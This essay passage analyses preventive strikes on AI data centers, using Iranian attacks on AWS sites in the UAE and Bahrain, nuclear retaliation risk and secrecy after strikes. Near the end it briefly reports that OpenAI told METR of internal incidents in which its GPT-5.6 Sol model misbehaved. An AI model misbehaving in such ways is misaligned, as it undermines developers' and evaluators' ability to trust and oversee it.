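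AWS divides each region into zones, which are groups of data centers meant to keep running if another zone fails. The attacks put two of the three UAE zones out of service and disrupted banks, payment platforms and other businesses. Within two days AWS warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran struck again over the following weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* dates the last reported strike to early April. It also says AWS expected restoration in the UAE to take several months and stopped billing customers there in the meantime.

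That proved optimistic, as AWS said in mid-September, more than six months after the first attack, that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as saying the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently.

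Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before a second zone there failed in April, so their interruption was far shorter than the site's outage. The same distinction between how long a site is down and how long its work is interrupted applies to Iran's bombed nuclear plants.

The Gulf attacks are only loosely comparable to an attack on a frontier AI project because they hit general cloud services. A bank can fairly easily rent space on another company's servers, but a developer that loses a cluster of 100,000 chips may not find another that size available. The attacks therefore cannot show how long a large training run would stop. They do show that attackers can put data centers out of use for many months without destroying a country's ability to compute.

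### Retaliation by a nuclear-armed target

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, whereas the United States and China have them and could each retaliate on a scale that those countries could not. When American officials considered attacking China before its first nuclear test in October 1964, they worried that even without a bomb it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

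Katzke and Futerman think a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack anyway. It might hope to keep the war limited by using conventional weapons or cyberattacks, and they think this hope could make an attack more likely.

In their argument, the reason to strike is that superintelligence might one day defeat nuclear deterrence. But the attacker would have to strike before anyone has superintelligence, while the target's nuclear weapons still work, so it would face the full risk of retaliation to avoid a danger that might never arrive.

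Even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh the other terms in the attack condition. With p at 0.4, d at 0.5 and H at 1,000, the benefit of a strike is 200, which exceeds a C of 150. Adding a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would do 10,000 units of harm raises C by 100 to 250, so the strike is no longer worthwhile. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone would put H far higher and might still favour attacking. For everyone else, the nuclear cases offer little reassurance, because no attacker in them ran this risk.

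### Driving the work into secrecy

After the Osiraq raid, Iraq built a larger program and hid it. The UAE may be responding to Iranian attacks in a similar way with AI, though without Iraq's aims. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says the UAE will now probably spread the project across a network of data centers and may put some of them underground. The report relies on unnamed sources, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

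Dispersing an AI project to protect it from attack has drawbacks. Delaney points out that protecting AI development against attack would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let a rival catch up. Training one model across distant sites may also be inefficient. A government could hardly hide gigawatts of power use completely, so outsiders would probably still know that it was running large data centers.

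After a strike, the attacker would know much less about what was happening inside the other country's AI projects. At present, some of the best public evidence about advanced AI comes from companies that volunteer it, with no treaty requiring them to. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and told it about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved. It also announced Astra's cyber abilities before releasing the model. A government whose data centers had just been bombed would have strong reasons to put such work under military control and stop the disclosures, as Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed sites. The attacker would then have to judge the next model without figures like those METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were themselves uncertain.
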